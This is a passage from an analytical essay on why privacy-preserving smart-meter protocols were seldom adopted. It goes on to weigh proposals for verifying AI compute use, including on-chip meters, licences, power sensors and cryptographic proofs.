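Meters were powerful enough to run the protocols, so weak hardware doesn't explain why few were deployed. Masking barely raised the processor load in the test with a hundred meters, and Microsoft judged that existing meters could do the arithmetic for a private bill in seconds.

Industry does object when cryptography is too slow. *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, describes a standard that required devices in electrical substations to sign their messages. A signature took tens of milliseconds, but some messages had to arrive within 4 milliseconds. Manufacturers refused, and the standards body began looking for a lighter method. A household meter, by contrast, has 15 or 30 minutes between readings.

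Networks and standards were a more serious obstacle. If they were the main obstacle, new features should appear only when companies replace their meters, and slowly even then. The Dutch timetable partly fits. According to *NextGen samen slim meten* (2025), a presentation by Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, its members began studying the next generation of meters in 2020, prepared the tender in 2024 and expect the meters from 2027. Mistakes in installed meters are also expensive. Anderson and Fuloria recall a South African model that gave customers maximum credit whenever the voltage dropped. Customers learned to cause the drop by throwing chains over power lines, and 55,000 meters had to be replaced because of the fault.

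However, companies have changed installed meters when they considered a danger serious enough. Early Dutch meters had a remote off switch, which an attacker could have used to black out homes or hospitals. Van Aubel and Poll report that the operators dropped the switch when the large-scale rollout began and used a software update to disable it in most older meters. Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook chapter *Monitoring and Metering* reports that the British industry added security mechanisms in the mid-2010s after similar warnings.

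Adding masking would be harder than disabling a switch, because meters from different manufacturers would have to exchange keys and calculate the same masks. But the industry had more than one opportunity to add it, since Dutch operators introduced new generations of meters in 2014 and 2017, after Kursawe and colleagues had published their protocol and Elster had shown that it worked.

The fragility of pairwise masks can explain why an operator would reject that protocol, but not why nobody adopted the others. Several other protocols for computing totals tolerate failures. Private billing doesn't depend on other meters, so a late message delays only one household's bill.

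Private billing met a different objection, about reliability. Microsoft reports that British energy retailers insisted on "utility robustness", meaning that essential processes must not depend on a customer's computer or broadband connection. This requirement rules out calculating the bill on the household's phone and leaves only the version with a more complicated meter.

### Which tasks need individual readings

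Defend and Kursawe found that too many business processes relied on individual readings for the industry to give them up. If that is the main reason, the tasks for which companies read meters should require the load profiles of particular homes. Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025), updated in February 2026, allows a rough test, because it tells Dutch customers why a network operator may read their meters. The first twelve uses on the list require these data:

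| What the operator reads | Number of uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or records of power cuts | 6 | Paying compensation after a long power cut |
| Voltage and solar power sent to the grid | 2 | Finding out why solar panels keep switching off |
| Solar power sent to the grid in one week | 1 | Finding unregistered solar panels |
| Daily or monthly meter readings | 2 | Billing a home that has no supplier |
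| The sum of many homes' quarter-hourly readings | 1 | Forecasting peaks in demand |

Most of these tasks concern a particular connection, so a protocol that produces only neighbourhood totals couldn't support them. But none of them requires a household's detailed consumption, and the only use that relies on quarter-hourly consumption needs just the sum. Van Aubel and Poll had already concluded in 2019 that network operators did not seem to need individual households' consumption data, although the operators' code of conduct allowed them to use it to detect theft.

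Suppliers can also do without load profiles for some tasks that seem to require them. Microsoft's white paper treats settlement as a second bill. The meter multiplies each reading by the wholesale value of electricity in that half-hour and reports only the monthly sum. If a home's readings are 2, 5 and 1 and the wholesale values are 6, 20 and 6, it reports 118. The supplier owes the total of these sums across all its customers. The same signed commitments would support both calculations, but settlement would reveal one more number about each household.

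Settlement rules would have to change to accept monthly sums, and an operator investigating a suspected theft might still need one home's readings. Settlement and theft investigation explain why companies want some individual access, but they don't explain well why companies would collect load profiles from everybody.

### A cheaper way to comply

Companies had a legal way to use detailed readings without changing their meters. Jawurek and colleagues reported in 2012 that access rules and other policy measures were the only protection in use. They wrote that regulators preferred rules because politicians, lobbyists and the public could understand and debate them, and because a government could change them without replacing expensive equipment.

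European data protection law also calls for companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose requires. Regulators could have read this as requiring suppliers to use a private billing protocol once one exists, but according to Jawurek and colleagues, neither regulators nor businesses did. They also noted that private systems might cost more simply because they were less common, which makes it hard for the first company to justify buying one.

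Cryptography adds little once a company has the readings, as the Dutch forecasting use shows. Operators already retrieve quarter-hourly data from some homes for suppliers and energy-saving services, so masking those readings would not protect them from the operators. Operators may now add the readings together for their own forecasts and use standard load profiles for the remaining homes. The total must cover enough connections that nobody can trace it to one of them, so operators must combine any area that has too few with others.

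The remaining safeguards are mostly organisational. Netbeheer Nederland's *Wat is Slim Netbeheer* lists a code of conduct approved by the data protection authority, trained and authorised staff, and a privacy risk assessment before each new use. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that operators would protect data from the next generation of meters with encryption and access permissions. These measures keep outsiders from reading the data but still rely on the operators to follow the rules.

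If companies choose the cheapest way to comply, strict rules should make cryptography more attractive, and there is some evidence that they do. Computable wrote that Dutch law did not allow operators to use detailed consumption data with conventional technology, which gave Stedin a reason to try an alternative. Busscher describes the same pressure at Alliander. In 2024, operators were allowed to read meters to solve problems on the local grid but not to prevent them, and a strict interpretation of privacy law forced Alliander to use totals so broad that they lost much of their value.

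Busscher mainly recommended persuading regulators and consumer groups to interpret the law more flexibly, with trials of encryption as a second priority. The rules changed before any operator put cryptographic totals into regular use. By February 2026, the approved list allowed operators to forecast overloads using ordinary sums.

### The split between cost and benefit

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University presented an economic analysis of electricity metering at a workshop in June 2010 and developed it in later papers. They start from the observation that a system is much harder to protect when the people who run it have different interests from the people who depend on it.

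Neither governments nor energy retailers had much to gain from meters that withheld readings from the retailer. Governments wanted smart meters to reduce energy use. In most countries, however, retailers would control the meters, and retailers earn more when customers use more and, in Anderson and Fuloria's view, benefit from confusing tariffs. Retailers also wanted a cheap way to deal with unpaid bills. With an old meter, a retailer had to get a court order and send a team to install a prepayment meter, but it could switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely.

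The same conflict affected how much data suppliers requested. Anderson and Fuloria describe a tariff of 30p per unit from 6pm to 9pm, 3p from midnight to 6am and 8p at other times. A supplier needs only three totals a month to calculate the bill, and the meter could send them in one signed message, but suppliers wanted all 48 readings a day.

Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett made a similar point to the British government and energy regulator in *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters* in 2010, adding that aggregated half-hourly data would be enough for settlement. They also warned that suppliers were installing meters before the government had completed its security rules, and that millions of meters already installed could create pressure to weaken those rules.

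Private billing has the same problem. The supplier would have to buy and test new software, retrain its staff and give up data it could use for forecasting or marketing, while the household would gain the privacy. Customers ultimately pay for much of the metering equipment. AARP's *Smart-Grid and Smart-Meter Technology* notes that US utilities typically add a surcharge to bills to recover the costs that savings don't cover. But customers don't choose the meter, so a household that cares about privacy can't buy a more private one.

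Who owns the meters clearly affects how well a rollout goes. In Spain, utilities bought meters jointly and required every manufacturer's meters to work with every other manufacturer's head-end, which kept the price below €50, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. In Ontario, where the province built a central system to collect readings from 73 local companies, the largest company spent more than $500 per meter on the devices and supporting systems. Anderson attributes much of the difference to ownership. These cases provide evidence about cost and coordination but little about privacy.

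Retailers' interests alone do not explain what happened in the Netherlands. Dutch network operators install and read the meters, do not sell electricity, and could use neighbourhood totals. Two of them took part in trials of private totals, but the operators did not adopt the technology. This suggests that, more broadly, the company that controls the meters must gain enough from private totals to justify the cost and trouble. Dutch operators could get most of the same benefit by negotiating access.

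### Private totals on phones and noisy tables in the census

Private statistics have had more success outside electricity. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published Prio, a protocol for private totals, in 2017. A phone or browser splits its answer into two random-looking shares, much as Garcia and Jacobs's meters split their readings, and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two sums combined give the total. The device also proves that its hidden answer is permitted, such as 0 or 1, so someone with a modified phone can't submit 50. If a phone goes missing, the servers can still total the other answers, because each answer has its own pair of shares.

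During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to help health authorities learn how well their exposure notification system worked. The system warned people who had been near someone infected. If a phone's owner agreed to share statistics, the phone added noise to its data and split the result into two shares. One share went to a server run by the Internet Security Research Group, a US non-profit, and the other to the National Institutes of Health. The statistics were used by several US states, where millions of people had switched on exposure notifications. Mozilla tested Prio in its Firefox browser in 2018 and later adopted a successor for some of its measurements.

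The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, which counted 331 million people. It published exact state populations but added noise to more detailed tables. The tables used for drawing electoral districts had a total epsilon of 19.61, far too high to give a strong guarantee by the formula given earlier. The Bureau had raised epsilon after users complained that early test versions were too inaccurate. Alabama sued to stop the use of noise, but a federal court rejected the challenge in 2021.

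Apple, Google and the Census Bureau controlled the software they had to change, which is one clear difference from electricity metering. Apple and Google could agree on a design and install it through updates that phones receive several times a year. The Census Bureau had to change only how it produced its own tables. Computing a private total for electricity requires meter manufacturers, network operators, head-end suppliers and a standards committee to cooperate, and the meters may stay in place for 15 years.

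Raw data was also harder to get from phones than from electricity meters. Apple and Google had no established right to collect people's exposure histories, and users could refuse to share anything, so Prio let health authorities learn something they would otherwise not have known. In electricity, private totals would often replace data that companies already had or could get by asking regulators.

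The census doesn't fit this second explanation, because the Bureau collects and keeps everybody's answers. It acted because the law forbids it to publish information that identifies people, and it had concluded from an internal test that its old protection was inadequate. In the test, the Bureau reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 census tables, matched them with other data, and correctly identified about one person in six. Some demographers dispute how much harm such an attack could do. No energy regulator seems to have ordered a comparable test of published load data.

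The two successful cases show that large organisations will accept the complexity of these techniques when they have a reason to, and that private totals can be practical even when some devices are missing. Two cases can't establish which difference mattered most.

### How much protection households wanted and needed

Some people in the energy industry would say that access rules were adequate and that the cryptography solved a problem few customers had. There is fairly good evidence that few customers asked for it. In British surveys, only a few per cent of people named privacy as a concern without being prompted. Van Aubel and Poll report that about 10% of Dutch consumers refused a smart meter in 2017 and 2% had theirs switched off administratively. Some of those people probably objected to other things, such as the cost of the programme, so these figures may overstate concern about privacy.

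Governments had more urgent problems. In *Vulnerability and resistance in the United Kingdom's smart meter transition*, Sovacool, Kivimaa and colleagues describe a British programme that was expected to cost at least £11 billion and whose start had slipped from 2014 to November 2016. Ministers had little reason to risk another delay for privacy protocols that few customers requested. Sovacool and colleagues also found that fewer than 5% of studies of the British rollout discussed consumer resistance, although this figure measures what researchers chose to study rather than how much consumers resisted.

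Operators, by contrast, suspected that the existing protection was too strict. *Onderzoek realtime data ontsluiting slimme meter*, a study commissioned by the operators' association Netbeheer Nederland, says that privacy and security laws hinder innovation, partly because people don't put the risks in perspective. Asghar and colleagues also call privacy a major obstacle to collecting data in real time. If they are right, private protocols had commercial value, because they could have given companies access to information that the law or their customers withheld.

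The known cases of misuse in the Netherlands were limited. Van Aubel and Poll describe a journalist who showed in 2015 that some energy service companies did not check customers' identities. In 2016, a supplier's employee deliberately requested a large volume of customer data without a valid reason. In 2017, a supplier's website showed annual consumption to anyone who entered an address. The 2016 and 2017 cases did not expose monthly or quarter-hourly readings. One likely reason is that Dutch operators leave detailed readings in the meter until a company requests them, so the central register contained only annual figures and contract details.

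PNNL likewise found no privacy violation that had disrupted grid operations. That is a narrow test, since a leak would mostly harm customers. PNNL also notes that a utility could still face fines and lose public trust.

Police have used consumption data far more than these incidents suggest. The West German search for a safe house in the 1970s targeted one armed group. In California, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District spent about a decade searching its customers' usage data for signs of cannabis growing and gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that took part in the lawsuit against the utility. A state court ruled in 2025 that the programme violated California's privacy law for utility customers.

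The Sacramento case is strong evidence against relying on access rules alone, because the disclosures continued for years even though the law already existed. But private billing would have only partly prevented them. The police were looking for unusually high consumption, which a monthly bill can reveal. The protocol would have hidden the daily pattern of lamps switching on and off. Hiding that pattern might have spared some of the innocent people who used a lot of electricity.

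In 2018, a US federal appeals court allowed the city of Naperville, Illinois, to collect smart meter readings every 15 minutes through its electricity utility. The court ruled that this was a search under the US Constitution but a reasonable one, partly because the city was collecting the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. The city did not have to show that cryptography couldn't have served the same purpose.

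### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that a cheaper legal route was available. British officials considered privacy technologies in 2012 and chose access rules instead. California's regulator heard a proposal for differential privacy but did not adopt it. Dutch operators obtained permission to use ordinary sums while cryptographic totals were still in trials.

The second cause is that those who would have paid for the protocols were not the ones who would have benefited. This explains why companies solved problems with the off switch but did not deploy private billing. The evidence for this cause is less direct, because no company has said publicly that it rejected a protocol to keep its customers' data. Low demand from households probably strengthened both causes, although we can't know from surveys what people would have chosen if offered a private meter at the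 same price.

Slow standards and networks rank third among the explanations. They delayed adoption, but the industry has had about 15 years and several generations of meters to overcome them. The need for individual readings ranks lower, since it applies to only some tasks and rarely requires a full load profile. One family of protocols is fragile when a meter fails, which is a good reason to avoid that family, but the problem doesn't apply to private billing. The claim that meters were too weak ranks last because measurements on real meters contradict it.

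## Proposals to meter AI compute

In May 2011, George Danezis and Markulf Kohlweiss, who had helped design several of the private electricity protocols, applied for a patent that also covers computing. The patent, Microsoft's *Privacy-preserving metering with low overhead*, was granted in the US in 2014 and lists electricity, car insurance and cloud computing among the things a meter could measure. For computing, the meter certifies a customer's use of a resource, and the customer's device proves that the bill is correct, as in private electricity billing.

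The patent's detailed examples concern utilities. Private billing suits ordinary cloud computing less well, because the provider owns the machines and can see when a customer uses them. The protocol hides this information only if the provider cannot already observe it, as in the example by Danezis and colleagues of an intelligence agency that leases processors and keeps them on its own premises. An AI company with its own data centre is in a similar position, because a regulator cannot directly see when it uses its machines.

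### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers meter their AI customers' usage to bill them. According to Ansari, the providers record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, what network connected the chips, and how much power and network capacity the chips used.

The number of chip-hours a customer uses, where a chip-hour is one chip for one hour, sets only an upper limit on the computation performed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If a customer rents 10,000 of these chips for 30 days and uses 40% of their capacity, the customer performs about $10^{25}$ operations, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The bill lists 7.2 million chip-hours, and it would be the same for any amount of computation up to $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

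These records require no new hardware, but each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$ operations.

Companies that own their chips don't need to bill anyone, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says the leading ones probably track compute meticulously to manage costs and plan capacity. Breaking the total down by use, such as training or serving customers, would be harder. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures for both the total and the breakdown.

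### Legal demands for compute figures

The AI Act's threshold applies to developers, but the US executive order revoked in January 2025 also covered cloud providers whose clusters had fast connections between machines and could run more than $10^{20}$ operations per second.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a related draft rule from January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to hand over the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. The draft was based on two orders, including the revoked one. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

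Lu argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to demand routine compute figures, but that demands for customers' data, or for a way to decrypt it, would face serious challenges. The draft rule risked making such demands, because a provider can't tell from hours of use what a model is capable of. The largest cloud providers also let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a provider may be unable to look at the data even if the law requires it. A meter that reported only the amount of compute used would avoid most of these problems.

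### What a chip could count

O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a meter could record:

| Quantity | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent between chips | Training or running a model on many chips |
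| Data exchanged with the host computer | Loading data and saving copies of the model |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is used |

Chips already have performance counters for many of these. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of an Nvidia chip's capacity is in use by combining the share of time its matrix units are active with its clock speed. Customers don't have to change their software. Converting the estimate into a number of operations also requires the number format, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

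Performance counters exist to help programmers find faults and improve speed, so the user can control and reset them. If the customer in the earlier example reset the counters after day 20, they would show only the last third of the work. A regulator could use the counters with a cooperative company, but they would be poor evidence against a dishonest one.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute favours counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and harder to falsify. But the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data, so clock cycles, much like chip-hours, give only an upper limit on the computation done. Recording several quantities would make cheating harder, because an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently, but it would also reveal more about the work.

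### A secure meter on the chip

O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters, which would count the same things as performance counters but keep the values out of the user's control. The chip would sign its counts with a key it created itself, so an inspector could check which chip a count came from.

The count also has to survive a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip rewrites it constantly. If the chip saved its count only once an hour, an operator could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes and erase almost an hour of work from the count each time. One remedy is a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Another is to add a fixed amount to the count whenever the chip starts, so that restarting never lowers it.

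The outside party would learn how much each chip had computed, without receiving the model, the training data or the code. How well this protects the operator depends on how often the chip reports. A yearly total reveals little, whereas hourly counts would form a load profile showing when a large training run began and ended.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the count is correct, because the chip will sign a false number if someone tampers with the circuit that feeds the meter. It doesn't prove that the operator has reported every chip either, so the inspector would need a reliable list of chips or some way to verify which ones work together.

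O'Gara and colleagues recommend that chips release data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for telephones with a built-in way for agencies to listen in. Concerns about privacy and security kept it from wide use, and AI companies could easily have the same concerns about a compulsory meter.

### An allowance that runs down

Petrie has also designed a system that works like a prepayment electricity meter. A regulator or other authority issues a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip subtracts its work from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator obtains another licence. A licence for $10^{21}$ operations would last about 29 days on an H100 running at 40% of its capacity.

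Each licence names one chip and has a serial number. The chip rejects licences meant for other chips and any whose serial number is not higher than that of the last licence it used, so an operator can't use a licence on another chip or use it twice. An operator could still save up licences for one very large training run. A secure clock on the chip would allow licences to expire.

Petrie's design enforces the allowance with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for adequate protection against attacks that measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

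The authority knows how much computation it has licensed, which is an upper limit on how much the chips perform. It doesn't learn when they run or what they compute, and no usage data have to leave the chip. In return, the operator gives the authority the power to shut the chips down. A government buying chips from a rival country might object to that more than to the loss of privacy. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some processors, but those licences don't have to withstand states trying to evade a treaty.

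### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. A *guarantee processor*, a small processor separate from the AI chip's main circuits, monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. The chip and the guarantee processor sit in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or, in a stricter version, disables the chip if somebody breaks in.

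The guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate stating, for example, that a training run stayed below $10^{26}$ operations. The outside party learns that the operator followed the rule without receiving the data used for the check.

Totalling the work of many chips risks double counting, because they constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. In flexHEG, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip and sends the whole list with the data. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip, so the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes.

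An operator could try to reset the compute count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into another cluster as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data, or that the system accept only data that is at least several months old. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching $10^{27}$ in successive runs would take more than two years.

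The detailed list is less private than the certificate, because it shows how many chips took part and how much each one did. Petrie and Aarne would allow operators to export the list with their results so that someone could later combine results without counting the same work twice. An operator that wanted to hide the size of its cluster would have to keep the list inside the system.

The method also assumes that each guarantee processor can measure how much its chip has computed. The measurement could come from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or power use, so the total is only as reliable as that source.

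The operator has to trust a device that has access to its work. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and scanning randomly chosen processors to check that they match it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two of them produce. Changes to the rules could require signatures from several governments, so that no single government could impose new restrictions.

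### Measuring from outside the chip

A data centre's electricity meter offers a check that doesn't depend on the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that states could use to verify an agreement. Two come from devices outside the chip: sensors that measure things like power, and network taps that intercept the data passing between chips. The other four are security features built into chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

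With power sensors, the operator declares what its chips have computed. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on a separate cluster to check that the declaration is accurate. They then compare the declared total with an estimate based on the data centre's power use. Electricity network operators look for theft in much the same way.

The estimate is less precise than a substation's reading, because the energy needed for an operation varies. If an operation takes between 1 and 1.2 units of energy, a data centre that used 120 units may have performed anywhere from 100 to 120 operations. An operator that declared 100 could be hiding another 20, and a wider range would leave room to hide more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this variation on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in bursts of about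 1.5 seconds, changing one factor at a time, and divided the energy used by the number of operations. The single-chip test didn't cover the cooling and other equipment that also use energy in a data centre.

Ansari adds that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. Ansari also found no published study of how often detecting AI training from power data raises false alarms.

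A power record contains no model or training data, but it can show when a large job was running. The cluster that repeats the work is a bigger risk to the operator because it has to handle real code and data. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small cluster that both sides can physically secure. A network tap would capture much more than a power sensor, so its data would need confidential analysis too.

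External devices could be added to existing chips, but inspectors would still need to find the data centres. An undeclared site would have no sensors, so inspectors would depend on intelligence, whistleblowers or satellite images. Baker and colleagues consider all six approaches plausible, but expect that operators could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

### What is ready to use

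Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing compute by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring are ready now. On-chip metering and flexHEG certificates still lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power from outside the chip.

Adapting performance counters would be the cheapest way to meter a chip, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat. Petrie's many small blocks back one another up but are exposed across the chip, while a guarantee processor is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term and enclosed processors for treaties. The enclosure wouldn't have to be unbreakable, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving evidence, although a flaw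 secretly added at the factory could affect them all.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari published these ratings, the chips would therefore become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped to deploy flexHEG by 2027 and suggested saving time by modifying the network cards attached to AI chips.

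*Trusted execution environments*, which are already on the market, are isolated parts of a chip that protect data even from the company operating the machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the chip records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key unique to that chip. An inspector could use the signed fingerprint to verify, without seeing the operator's data, that an approved counting program was running. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use the technology in private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it.

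The inspector would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is difficult to audit. Petrie and Aarne think this approach might be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted access to the machines.

### The cost of proving the computation itself

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but proving every step of AI training takes far more computation than the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving a 30-day run on the same machines would take about 82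 years.

Xia and colleagues also measured six proof programs and found that no single part of the work is always the largest. The proof has to show that the computation used the committed model weights, and the work this required hardly changed as inputs grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). The work of handling intermediate results kept growing. Memory can become a limit before time does. A fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80.

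Proofs that a model produced a particular answer have become much faster. One system in the review takes about 13 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer one, Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. But these proofs don't show how much computation went into training the model. The electricity protocols suggest that showing this would be a much smaller task, since it would only require proving the sum of counts that a trusted meter has already signed.

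## Applying the electricity protocols to compute

If AI chips signed counts of their own operations, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, a company with thousands of chips would resemble a household with thousands of meters and a single bill. The private billing protocol by Rial and Danezis suits this case better than the protocols for neighbourhood totals, which hide each home's readings even from the party that adds them up. An AI company knows what its own chips have done, so it only has to hide the details from the *verifier*, the outside party (such as a regulator, treaty organisation or rival government) that checks its total.

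The parts correspond as follows:

| Electricity | Compute |
|---|---|
| Household | Chip operator |
| Supplier | Verifier |
| Meter maker | Chip maker |
| Reading | Operations a chip performs in one interval |
| Tariff | Rule, such as a limit on operations |
| Bill | Total number of operations, or proof that it is within the limit |
| Substation meter | Data centre's electricity meter |

This mapping and the worked example below are inferences from the electricity protocols. Neither O'Gara and colleagues nor Rial and Danezis describe such a design.

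### A daily total from four chips

Suppose a rule limits an operator's four H100s to a combined $10^{20}$ operations a day. If one unit is $10^{19}$ operations, the limit is 10 units. An H100 running at full speed on 16-bit numbers would perform about 8.6 units a day.

At midnight, each chip makes a commitment to its count and signs it together with a counter. It gives the operator the signed commitment and the opening. In the toy arithmetic used earlier, with the prime 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, the chips might produce these numbers:

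| Chip | Count | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | |

The operator sends the verifier the four signed commitments, the total of 9 and the combined random number of 13. The verifier checks the signatures and multiplies the commitments. The product, 11,232, leaves a remainder of 8. The verifier then calculates $2^9 \cdot 3^{13}$, which also leaves 8, so the total is correct. If the operator had claimed a total of 7, the result would have been 2 and the check would have failed.

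The verifier now knows that the four chips performed $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, but not how they divided the work. It also knows how many chips there are, because each has its own commitment. Daily totals would show the verifier the whole cluster's load profile, including when a large training run began. If the rule sets a monthly limit, the operator can combine the 120 commitments from 30 days and open only their sum.

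The operator could also keep the total secret and prove only that it is within the limit. The difference between the limit and the total is 1, and the range proof described earlier works because $4 \times 1 + 1 = 5 = 0^2 + 1^2 + 2^2$. If the chips had performed 12 units, the difference would be −2, and no three squares add up to −7. The operator needs only one such proof per report, however many chips it has.

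All this takes little computing. At the speed Rial and Danezis measured for their fast version, a single processor core could check the combined commitments of 100,000 chips in about four seconds, plus the time to check the signatures. The commitments would take about 26 MB.

### A fifth chip that the operator never declared

Suppose the operator has a fifth chip in another building, and it performs 3 units. The real total is 12, which breaks the rule. The operator submits the same four commitments as before, and the check succeeds again because it doesn't include the fifth chip's count.

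The counter that stops a household from leaving out an expensive evening can show that the reports from a known chip are complete, but not that the list of chips is complete. Each chip numbers its own reports, so a verifier that has received report 211 from chip D expects number 212 the next day. The fifth chip may number its reports too, but the verifier has never received one and doesn't know that the series exists.

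An electricity supplier knows which meters its customers have. A compute verifier would need a list of chips from somebody other than the operator, most obviously the chip makers. Ansari considers a registry of advanced chips feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023.

Random inspections could help enforce the registry. At 40% of capacity, about 3,200 H100s could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. Suppose an operator with 100,000 registered chips moved 3,200 of them to a secret site. If inspectors arrived at short notice and asked to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the operator might say that the missing chips had broken. It would therefore have to keep broken chips for inspection.

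This method can't find chips that never entered the registry, such as those from a factory outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres as separate problems. Signed counts mainly address undeclared work in known data centres.

A data centre's electricity meter might reveal an unmetered chip in the building, much as a substation meter reveals an unmetered home, but the check would be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found in experiments that the energy used per operation varied about 13-fold with the number format. The researchers also built cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones while doing substantial hidden work.

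### Chips can move

A home is connected to the grid at a fixed point, so a household that bypasses its meter still draws power through a local network that somebody else measures. But a chip can run wherever it has power and cooling, and several sites can share a job. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, pessimistically assumes that such training will become almost as efficient as training in one place. If that happens, a verifier would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

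The verifier may not have to find every chip, because a handful of hidden chips could not do the work that Baker and colleagues want to verify. Their proposals cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the system can locate only chips that reply, so it would make a registry more useful without replacing it.

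### The operator may be a state

A government that tampers with a compute meter might gain a military advantage and has laboratories to help it, whereas a household that tampers with its electricity meter can save some money and has few tools. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security usually protects users from attackers, but with compute metering the users may be the attackers. Electricity companies can also send someone to examine a suspicious meter, while a government could refuse to let inspectors in.

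Ansari replies that a compute meter needs to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspections. The risk of detection should deter a government that wants to cheat secretly, but not one willing to break the agreement openly. In that case, a broken seal or a refused inspection would at least warn the other parties.

Compute also differs from electricity in who might conspire with the manufacturer. A household mainly has to fear that its supplier has arranged for the meter to leak readings. With AI chips, the operator may suspect that chips from the verifier's country leak information, while the verifier may suspect that chips from the operator's country undercount.

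The operator can reduce the risk of leaks by using the stronger version of Rial and Danezis's cryptographic protocol, which hides the meter's output from the other party. If its proofs took as long as those in the general version, one core would need about 70 minutes to generate the proofs for a daily report on 100,000 chips and two and a half hours to verify them, which would be very little computation for a company with that many AI chips.

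No proof can detect a chip that undercounts, because every proof starts from the number the chip has signed. Inspectors could run a job of known size on randomly chosen chips and check the signed counts against that size, although a chip designed to undercount might detect the test and count correctly during it.

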